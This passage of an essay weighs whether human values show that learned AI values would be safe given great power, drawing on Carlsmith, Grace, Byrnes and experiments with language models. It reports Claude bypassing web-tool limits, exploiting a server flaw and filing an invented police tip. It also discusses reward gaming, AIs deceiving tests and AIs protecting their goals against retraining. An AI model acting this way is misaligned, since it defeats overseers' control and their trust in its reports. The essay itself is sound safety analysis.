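People with power are not a random sample of humanity. Bendahan and colleagues point out that corrupt people may seek power, so corruption among officials doesn't prove that holding office corrupted them. The formula for the share of fanatics among people who gain power also applies to people who would abuse it. If 5 percent of people would abuse absolute power, and they were ten times as likely as others to obtain it, they would make up about a third of absolute rulers. Tyrants may therefore make human values look worse than they usually are.

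Selection can also keep dangerous people out of power. Political parties reject some candidates who seem dangerous, and a person who frightens potential allies may never win. Studying heirs to thrones reduces these selection effects, because heirs receive power by birth. Leopold was an heir, but he inherited only the constitutional throne of Belgium. He gained absolute power in the Congo after years of looking for a colony elsewhere.

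Bendahan assigned leaders at random, and those who gained more power still made more selfish choices, so corruption can't be explained entirely by the kind of people who seek power. Brännlund's lottery winners showed no sign of seeking office after they won. Most people may never find out how they would use great power because they don't want it enough to pursue it.

Selection continues after people take power. A ruler who jails the opposition instead of risking defeat in a free election may stay in office for decades. Long-serving autocrats are therefore more likely to have been willing to do whatever kept them in power.

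## Do humans prove that learned values can be given power safely?

Tyrants show how much harm a person with human values can do when nobody can stop them. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory, drew a more hopeful lesson from ordinary people. In 2022 they argued that humans are an existence proof that crude rewards can give rise to care for real things and other people. On their account, people start life with only crude inborn rewards, yet most come to love particular people and would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. Turner and Pope think researchers should find out how the brain produces this care.

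Critics answer that evolution made people kind because kindness helped their ancestors reproduce, and that no such pressure acts on AI. Defenders of the argument reply that this explains why the process that makes people kind exists, but not how it works. They argue that researchers could learn from that process without repeating evolution, just as the Wright brothers could learn from birds without evolving new ones.

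Turner and Pope warn against treating a person as a black box by observing how people behave and predicting the same of a different kind of mind. They do not claim that AI will turn out kind because people did, and their warning also applies to pessimists who infer from people's cruelty to animals that AI will be cruel to people. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes. If researchers understood what makes people care about each other, they might likewise build something more reliable than any person.

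### Possible, common or safe

The human example could support three claims, and each needs different evidence. The weakest is that crude rewards *can* produce a mind that cares about others for their own sake. One clear case is enough, and there are many. For example, one participant in the debate, a vegan, considers animals as morally important as human children, even though animals can't reciprocate. The participant suspects that this concern grew out of the instincts that lead parents to protect their young.

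The claim that such values are *common* is bolder. Testing it would require a representative sample of people who could profit from harming others without anyone finding out. The Swiss leadership experiments came fairly close, although the leaders were students, and the results were discouraging. In ordinary life, people lie and steal far less than they could, which is more encouraging, but this may be partly because of police, gossip and the prospect of meeting the same people again.

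The boldest claim is that these values would stay safe in a mind with far more power than anyone has had. Establishing this would require observing how behavior changes as power grows, up to the level in question, or understanding the brain's process well enough to predict the result. Examples of kind people with ordinary power are not enough, however many there are.

Some defenders of the existence proof are encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Picking out the most caring person in about 1,000 takes only as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If that little selection can find someone much kinder than average, engineers who understood the causes of kindness might go much further. But the ranking would depend on how people behave with ordinary power, and the person who ranks first may not be the kindest when given a dictator's power. In the Swiss experiments,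 a high score for honesty did not reduce the effect of gaining power.

### How people treat the weak

People have mostly lived among others about as strong as themselves, and some of their decency may depend on this. A healthy person has a selfish reason to support a system that protects the sick, because anyone can fall ill. A society of such people might adopt the rule that everyone has equal worth, and then apply it even to people who have never had any power. A mind that never expected to be weak would lack this selfish reason. One critic doubted that a person who could always win conflicts by destroying the other side, even as a child, would care much about anyone, and a defender of the existence proof agreed.

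Parents are the best evidence that care can survive a great imbalance of power. A mother could do almost anything to her baby, but most mothers feed, comfort and protect it. However, natural selection acted directly on how parents treat their young, since neglected babies left fewer descendants. Parents' power is also limited, because relatives and neighbors may step in, and it shrinks as the child grows up.

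People have just as much power over farm animals and use it very differently. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts the number of land animals slaughtered for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion, nearly eleven per person. The number rose 1.85 percent in a year, while the human population grew 0.87 percent. According to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), about 74 percent of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms, or around 23 billion at any one time. In the United States the share is about 99 percent. The global figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on assumptions that nobody has clearly documented. Estimates for farmed fish are even less certain, ranging from 39 billion to 216 billion.

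Few of the people who buy this meat want animals to suffer, but they want cheap food, and the animals' welfare has little influence on what they buy. Even the professional ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Rust's study were not very different. A mind that cared about humanity only as much as most shoppers care about chickens could do terrible things to people without hating them.

Many of these shoppers are also devoted parents, so having power over a weaker creature doesn't by itself make people callous. How they treat it seems to depend on whether they have come to care about that kind of creature, and evolution gave people much less reason to care about chickens than about their own children.

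No parent, farmer or ruler has had the kind of power that worries AI researchers. Spain's conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a smaller force with modern weapons could probably do the same today. But no soldier can take over the world alone. Even a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers, and coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another. Everyone in the historical record has needed other people, so history can't show how someone with human values would act if they didn't need anyone else.

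### Would people be ruinous to one another?

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the mind in charge lacked one component of human values. For instance, a mind that never got bored might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. AI researchers call a mind whose ideal future is worthless to people a "paperclipper", after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

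Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what happens if we apply the same reasoning to people. His argument has three premises:

- Even slightly wrong values are ruinous when an agent optimizes for them hard enough.
- Some agent will gain control of the future and optimize that hard.
- People's values differ, and would still differ after long reflection.

If all three are true, most people are paperclippers to one another. Believers in pure pleasure might even split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each faction would find the others' ideal universe nearly worthless. By the same reasoning, someone whose values shift a little after reading a book or falling in love would be a danger to the person they used to be.

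Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclipper would. The argument shows that anyone who trusts people more than AI has to give up or qualify at least one premise.

Yudkowsky relies on the first two premises when he argues that AI is dangerous. To trust humans with the future, he would have to deny that their values remain very different after reflection. Carlsmith calls the claim that they converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly everything of value. Many people's wants are also selfish or limited to their own families. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they would still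 want different outcomes even if they agreed on all the facts. Perhaps people's selfish wants would be satisfied once they had enough, and their concern for others would decide the rest. But then, Carlsmith points out, engineers could try to give an AI wants that can be satisfied too.

Shard theorists can instead qualify the premise about optimization, because they deny that a mind with learned values must turn them into a single score and maximize it. Carlsmith puts most weight on the balance of power. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and competing institutions stop anyone from imposing their own ideal on everyone else. On this view, the imagined human dictator is frightening mainly because nothing checks their power.

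A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the worry about other minds' values could also count against ordinary population growth. If adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for a person, then each new human would be bad for everyone already alive. In a world of 8 billion people, each person has on average a tenth of the share of power they would have among 800 million, but few would expect to be better off in the less populated world. Newcomers also invent things, trade and do useful work. The objection is a good reply to anyone who fears every difference in values, but a weaker reply to Carlsmith, because newcomers are welcome mainly when they have something to gain from cooperating, and a mind that could take whatever it wanted would not need to trade.

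Small differences should also matter much less for the motives Carlsmith emphasizes in his later work, which filter out particular actions. Suppose Bob and Sally both refuse to lie but disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical cases count as lying. If Sally can be trusted in an unusual situation, Bob probably can too, because both only reject clearly dishonest acts rather than search for the most honest act imaginable. People show that this can work, since they disagree about a great deal without trying to kill everyone who disagrees with them.

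### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts rejects the premise that small differences in values are ruinous. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk), Grace argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. Different people's values fall in different places within the region, and one person might end up in several places depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside the region would be no worse, on average, than a stranger in charge of the future. Pessimists therefore need to show that an AI's values will be too far from human values, not just that they will be imperfect.

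Grace thinks Yudkowsky's examples concern a special kind of error, in which a component of value is missing entirely. An invented example shows how this differs from giving a component too little weight. Anna thinks a good world needs both pleasure and variety. She scores a world as √(*p* × *v*), where *p* and *v* are the percentages of its resources that go to each. Her ideal is an even split, which scores 50. The table shows how she would score worlds designed by rulers who give variety less weight than she does.

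| Share the ruler gives to variety | Anna's score | Share of her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 49.0 | 98% |
| 30% | 45.8 | 92% |
| 10% | 30.0 | 60% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 20% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

Anna loses very little if a ruler with complete control of the world somewhat undervalues variety, but she loses everything if the ruler gives it no weight. Grace compares leaving out a value to leaving the nose off a face. The result looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever make this mistake, whereas a child drawing from memory does. Similarly, someone who tries to write down all of human values might forget boredom, while a system that learns from many examples may not.

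Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some differences between an AI's values and human values are harmless. Suppose people rate possible worlds from 0 to 100, and an AI's rating of every world is within 1 point of theirs. A world that people rate at 100 gets at least 99 from the AI. The AI's favorite world must therefore get at least 99 from the AI, so people will rate it at 98 or more.

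Jenner and Treutlein expect an AI's ratings to be nearly perfect in ordinary situations and very wrong in a few strange ones. For example, an AI might tamper with every camera and sensor so that people believe all is well when it isn't. If its training rewarded whatever looked good to people, it could rate this deception as highly as a real success. Jenner and Treutlein think people's disagreements are milder, because presumably everyone would object to the deception if they knew about it. They also doubt the comparison with faces. Producing a typical face requires only imitation, but a program that searches for the image its face detector rates highest tends to find something that isn't a face.

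Their distinction explains why people might be safer for one another than an AI would be, but it doesn't cover every human disagreement. Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, agree about ordinary cases but not about an empty universe. So some people's values differ in the way that Jenner and Treutlein consider dangerous. Such differences have done little harm so far, at least partly because nobody has had the power to empty the universe.

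Grace adds a larger region of values that are bad in themselves but that incentives keep tolerable. Most of the time, even very cruel people do nothing terrible, because it wouldn't be in their interest. *Alignment is social* similarly describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that social norms and institutions make it "tolerably safe" to delegate tasks to people, and that AI systems lack these constraints.

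People may behave well because they have good values or only because they have incentives to, which complicates the existence proof. Grace concedes that the range of values that lead to good behavior under such incentives probably shrinks as a mind becomes more capable. The police can make a would-be thief obey the law, but only personal values restrain a thief who can defeat the police.

### Social drives as a starting point

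Steven Byrnes wants to use what is known about human kindness to design AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, machines with sufficiently similar motives probably could too. But he advises against copying human drives exactly, because they developed in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and include bloodlust and a hunger for status.

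Byrnes would start with two of these drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. A powerful AI with no other motive might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire thinks well of us. In people, it gradually develops into pride in being honest or helpful and respect for other people's wishes, which restrain the simpler wish to maximize pleasure. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

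Even these two drives could fail in a machine. People's sympathy seems to depend on inborn responses to faces, voices and ways of moving. These responses reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, but people disagree about whether to care about flies. An AI with similar responses might not care about human beings, or might care about teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare. People also stop themselves from sympathizing when it would be unpleasant, which may partly explain why so many can ignore factory farms.

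Byrnes considers whether honesty would survive a great imbalance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, but a superintelligent machine could be certain that nobody would ever catch it. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it. Yet people also want to be worthy of figures they couldn't brainwash, such as Jesus or even a cartoon character. Byrnes notices that he hates to lie even to people who wouldn't mind, but hardly cares if he annoys someone with an opinion he is sure of. This suggests that his honesty comes more from pride than from fear. He concludes that some virtues can withstand extreme differences in power, but that they don't develop automatically.

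Byrnes thinks the most promising route begins with something a mind already enjoys. A man who loves wine may come to admire other people who love it, and then take pride in his own knowledge of it. Similarly, someone who hates confusion and loves to understand things may become proud of telling the truth. A mind that starts out wanting approval may instead learn to seem honest, because that earns approval. Byrnes bases much of this on his own temperament, so it is more a hypothesis about one kind of person than a finding about people in general.

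Sympathy must also be strong enough to have an effect without overwhelming everything else. Byrnes expects that some range would work, but nobody knows where it is. An AI that respected society's norms and also wanted everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible might slowly change the norms until they permitted what it wanted. Byrnes thinks a far-sighted AI might notice this drift and object to it, but he can't show that it would. His proposals are for a future in which many groups can soon build machines that learn as brains do. He expects that future to end in human extinction, and aims only to find plans with a better chance of preventing it.

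## How far does the human evidence carry over to trained AI systems?

Today's AI systems learn differently from brains. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict a large amount of human writing. They then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly and, increasingly, for completing tasks such as fixing a program. The resulting model has no body or family, and it can run as thousands of identical copies. Some of these differences from people make extreme outcomes more likely, and others make them less likely.

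### No built-in point of enough

In Keramati and Gutkin's model of thirst, even a perfect maximizer stops drinking at its set point. Software has no body to set one, so an AI will stop at "enough" only if its designers or its training supply a target. This makes AI more likely than people to continue past a useful amount. Designers do have ways to supply targets, however. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that can solve some problems with targets directly, whereas earlier methods needed a specially designed reward.

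In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two small, older language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, keep to a target when they have one. Each model attempted each 100-step task ten times. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. After each step the model saw its reward, which was lower the further the quantity was from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

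When both models had to keep two independent quantities near their targets, they often failed, usually after a good start. The table shows part of one run by GPT-4o mini.

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 287 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 97 | 0 | 315 | 6 | 10,342 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

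The model kept A close to its target but added more and more of B. A reward maximizer would have stopped, because every addition lowered the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent actions. If so, the result weakens the reassuring reading of the human case, because a mind made of learned habits, with no total to maximize, can still reach an extreme if one of those habits is to continue whatever it was doing.

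In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two goods, with each additional unit of a good worth less than the last. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits but soon gave everything to the first good, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training simply adds different goals together. If every unit counts the same, 1,076 and 154 are worth as much as 615 of each. If the value of each good is instead the square root of its total, the uneven split is worth about 45.2 and the even split about 49.6. A hint about balance improved results, although GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

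*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, gives examples of failure but no overall failure rate. It reports that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong.

More capable models may do better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested groups of identical models that shared a simulated fishery for 12 months. GPT-4o mini and most other small models typically took more than 70 percent of the fish in the first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the stock for the whole year. Several weaker models lasted longer when the test drew attention to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Sharing a fishery is a different problem from meeting two targets, but the results suggest that models sometimes fail to show restraint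 because they lack competence.

### Rewards that miss what nobody sees

AI systems also lack the social drives that evolution gave people, which makes them more likely to use extreme means. Steven Byrnes explains why in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which is about future AI that would learn somewhat like brains do. With enough learning, such an AI's desires would match the reward very closely, including the reward's errors. If the reward depends on human approval, a capable AI might discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families.

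Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1, a shortcut the grader misses earns 1.2, and a shortcut the grader catches earns −1. If the grader catches 5 percent of shortcuts, shortcuts earn 1.09 on average, so training strengthens the desire to take them. The grader would have to catch more than 9 percent to reverse this. Now suppose the learner also feels guilty about every shortcut, and the guilt is worth −0.5. Even a shortcut the grader misses would then earn only 0.7, so honest work would earn more whether or not the grader catches the shortcut.

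Byrnes illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him a worse bargain each day. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by getting a speck of dust into a distant alien's eye. By the tenth, he can destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. He suspects that the brain learns compassion mainly when other people are present and stops revising it when they are absent, so people don't unlearn it each time they get away with hurting someone far away. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behavior lacks this protection.

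One reader objected that for most of history people lived beside slaves without much compassion for them. The reader credits much of people's later concern for strangers to culture and reasoning, which an AI could learn from human writing. If that is right, an AI's lack of inborn drives matters less than Byrnes thinks.

Engineers have standard ways to stop a program from fitting its training data too closely, such as ending training early or favoring simple solutions. These help when the intended behavior is simpler than the unwanted behavior. Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler than "don't get caught being misleading". Both require understanding what another person believes, and the AI might well learn not to get caught before it learns not to mislead, because getting caught leads directly to other people's annoyance.

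Preventing further changes to an AI's desires also creates a problem, because the AI must then apply vague concepts to situations it has never met. When a person asks whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they consult their own feelings. An AI without those feelings has only learned associations, and Byrnes thinks it could make blatant mistakes. He offers no solution to this dilemma.

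Optimizing an AI system against a faulty measure is already a practical problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic process that kept rewriting an AI agent's instructions to get better scores from an AI judge. Because of a labeling mistake, the judge marked the agent wrong for correctly pointing out missing tax clauses. The process removed the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. Using the faulty judge once would have produced one wrong score, but repeatedly optimizing against it made the agent permanently lose an ability.

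### What human writing supplies

Early training on human writing gives a language model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape its motives. Carlsmith considers this an important difference from evolution, since early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. The difference makes strange goals less likely than the evolution analogy suggests. But people have these concepts too, so training on human writing makes AI more like people without making it more moderate than they are. A system can also understand honesty without caring about it.

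Human writing also describes human faults. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (NeurIPS 2026), Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so players lost an average of 10 percent of each stake. Each game began with $100, and the model could stop at any time. Depending on the model, 0 to 3.1 percent of games ended in bankruptcy when every bet was $10, and 5 to 72 percent did when the model could bet between $5 and $100.

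Larger bets explain part of the increase. To find what explained the rest, the researchers gave one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, one additional freedom at a time.

| What the model could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because every stake was $70 | 2% |
| One stake of up to $70, which it then had to keep | 5% |
| A new stake of up to $70 in every round | 85% |
| A new stake of up to $100 in every round | 80% |

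With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose again, it played about 16 rounds. In a separate investment game, asking the six models to set their own profit goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent. The models also raised their targets during play in nearly half of these games, much as people's aspirations rise with their income. Telling them to maximize their final balance made no clear difference.

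In the slot-machine games, stopping immediately gives the highest expected balance, so a player that maximized expected balance well would not have played. An instruction to maximize expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that came with variable betting. These losses, like the runaway runs in *BioBlue*, did not come from maximizing well.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe only a pattern of behavior, and they do not claim that the models felt cravings. The models may have picked up the pattern from descriptions of gamblers. Direct imitation seems to explain little of it, though, since showing a model an example of a player who kept raising the stakes increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. All six models are much weaker than the best current ones.

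### Unfamiliar cats and the most cat-like image

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that an AI can use a concept without maximizing it. In his November 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he compares recognizing a cat in a photograph unlike any in the training data with making the most cat-like image possible. A program can do well at recognition even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. To make the most cat-like image, it must search for whatever its concept rates highest, so small errors in the concept matter much more.

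Suppose a program examines 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 other pictures. It accepts every cat and mistakenly accepts one other picture, a patterned blob, which gets the highest score. Someone who picks an accepted picture at random will get a cat 1,000 times out of 1,001, but someone who picks the highest-scoring picture will always get the blob.

Carlsmith thinks motives that rule out particular actions, such as a refusal to lie, work like recognition. An AI's concept of honesty would need to be accurate only for the situations the AI encounters.

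Even if an AI with a slightly wrong concept of honesty did look for the most honest action, Carlsmith expects the result to be less dangerous than maximizing a long-term goal. Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, because power helps it control the future. Choosing an action for its own qualities gives no such reason by default. Carlsmith adds that he has seen arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous, but no similar argument about slightly wrong filters.

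### Getting around a restriction

Constraints are less reliable when an AI is searching for ways around them. Carlsmith's most serious concern is that an AI with a long-term goal will find a plan that satisfies the letter of its constraints but is just as harmful as the plans they exclude. An AI that refuses to lie might take over without lying, or build another AI that lies for it. Copying human scruples perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because those scruples may also allow some routes to power.

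AI systems may search more widely than people, which makes this danger greater. Suppose a filter mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a person thinks of five harmful plans, the chance that the filter approves at least one is about 1 in 2,000. If an AI generates 100,000, the chance is more than 99.99 percent. If the AI then chooses the approved plan that best serves its goal, it may choose one the filter misjudged.

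It is also difficult to decide how strong the filter should be. An AI that dislikes lying only a little will lie when enough is at stake, but one that treats lying as absolutely forbidden may become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it says could count as a lie, much as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep checking a locked door. Carlsmith therefore favors strong but limited motives, and admits that the right balance may be hard to find. One reader of his essay doubted that training would instill such motives deeply, arguing that people have them largely because they want to think well of themselves, whereas AI training mostly rewards results.

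Rewarding AI systems for finishing tasks makes workarounds more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes real examples from its own model, Claude. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. When its tool for fetching web pages would not open certain addresses, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits. In other cases it reached data that required an access token or a fee, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that one submission was an invented tip to the police.

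Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world effects. It still cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The report describes selected cases, so it can't show how often Claude stops at a restriction.

Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents in September, in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models did nothing beyond trying to solve the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In all these cases the models pursued ordinary goals by unusual means, which is closer to a traveler phoning in a bomb threat to avoid missing a flight than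 to a machine covering the galaxy with smiling faces.

### Do language models choose what they rate highest?

How much a wider search matters depends on whether AI systems choose by argmax. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices.

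Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time. This suggests that AI may choose more like a maximizer as it becomes more capable, which would make human moderation a worse guide to its behavior. But picking a painting from one museum is a much narrower task than searching all possible plans, and even the largest models often named a different option.

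For many goods, the value a model placed on an amount *N* closely followed the formula

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for that good. On this curve, going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 10 million to 20 million. The preference is therefore open-ended, but it does not lead a maximizer to put everything into one good. If *a* is 3 for one good and 1 for another, and both cost the same, the best division of a budget is 75 percent and 25 percent. Human happiness also rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so in this respect the models resemble people. A system with such preferences would pursue a mixture of things but would always have a use for more resources.

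Some of the scores were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might have denied this if asked directly. But larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. All this evidence comes from brief answers about imaginary outcomes, which predict a model's actions no more reliably than people's statements about how much money they would want predict theirs.

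### Designers who can inspect and retrain

An AI is less likely to reach extremes than a person with similar values and power, because developers can examine and change it in ways that were impossible with King Leopold. They can put a model in thousands of simulated positions of authority before giving it a real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

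Developers can also intervene inside a model. Lee and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high bets from low ones, and adding this pattern to the activity of two models changed how much they wagered. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on American census data. This reduced its political bias, including in situations it wasn't trained on.

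These tools work only as well as the judgments they rely on. Retraining on a grader's mistakes can make a system worse, as the removal of the tax rules showed, and punishing only the misconduct people notice may teach an AI to hide what it does wrong. Carlsmith also worries that an AI could behave well in tests to mislead its developers. A safe test has to differ somehow from a situation where the AI really could seize power, and a capable enough system might notice the difference.

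### Copies, self-editing and long lives

A person who fears addiction can avoid cigarettes but can't easily adjust how quickly their brain learns to want them. Byrnes points out that an AI with access to its own code might directly adjust how it learns to want things. It could stop its desires from changing or build a successor that shared them. Whether this leads to extreme outcomes depends on what the AI already wants, because it could use the same methods to protect moderate values from corruption or to keep a dangerous goal from being corrected.

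Byrnes expects most AIs with long-term goals to protect those goals, just as someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He doesn't think this is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to imagined futures in which their preferences had changed, although this doesn't show that they would resist retraining.

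Copying a model makes extremes more likely because it removes variety. Officials with different values may object to different orders, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models grow more capable, so even different models may vary less than people do. Copies could also check one another's work without getting tired, but they would tend to miss the same errors.

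AI systems have no natural lifespan, which also makes extreme outcomes more likely. Death eventually removes every human ruler, including those who have imprisoned all their opponents. If a regime with a 1 percent annual risk of mass killing lasted 300 years, it would have a 95 percent chance of committing at least one. An AI could also pursue plans that take centuries to produce results, which few people would start. Developers now replace their models often, so this difference will matter only if an AI can avoid replacement.

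### Which human findings transfer best and worst?

The findings that carry over best depend on selection and learning in general rather than on human biology. A training set can fail to limit an AI's preferences in one direction, as natural selection failed to limit birds' preference for large eggs. The optimizer's curse applies to anything that picks the highest of many imperfect estimates. The tax rules disappeared because an automatic process optimized for a faulty score, much as companies optimize for sales by making food that is hard to stop eating.

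Evidence about people who gain power also carries over fairly well to AI systems. Any agent that pursues a goal hard can harm whatever it ignores, as Leopold did in the Congo. The Swiss leaders endorsed a norm, then broke it when they could earn more by doing so, and task rewards can put similar pressure on an AI. But the leaders' reasons may have been specifically human, so the size of the effect could be very different in AI systems.

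The evidence from human prohibitions is harder to apply to AI systems. The people who became angrier when researchers offered them money for sacred land show that a mind can hold a value it won't trade for rewards. Carlsmith's filters would need something similar. But pride, shame and group loyalty strengthen people's prohibitions, and nobody knows whether training can make an AI's prohibitions as strong without them.

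Figures on how common moderation is among humans carry over poorly to AI systems. The share of drug users who become dependent, or of people who turn down a $100 billion lottery prize, describes varied individuals with human bodies and social lives. Surveying 1,000 copies of one AI model would be closer to asking one person 1,000 times. If that model had a rare dangerous trait, nearly all the copies would have it.

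Findings that rest on particular human drives, such as thirst or parental love, transfer worst. Lottery winners reduce their working hours partly because they get tired and want time with their families. An AI has none of these reasons to stop unless someone builds them in or it learns something equivalent from human writing.
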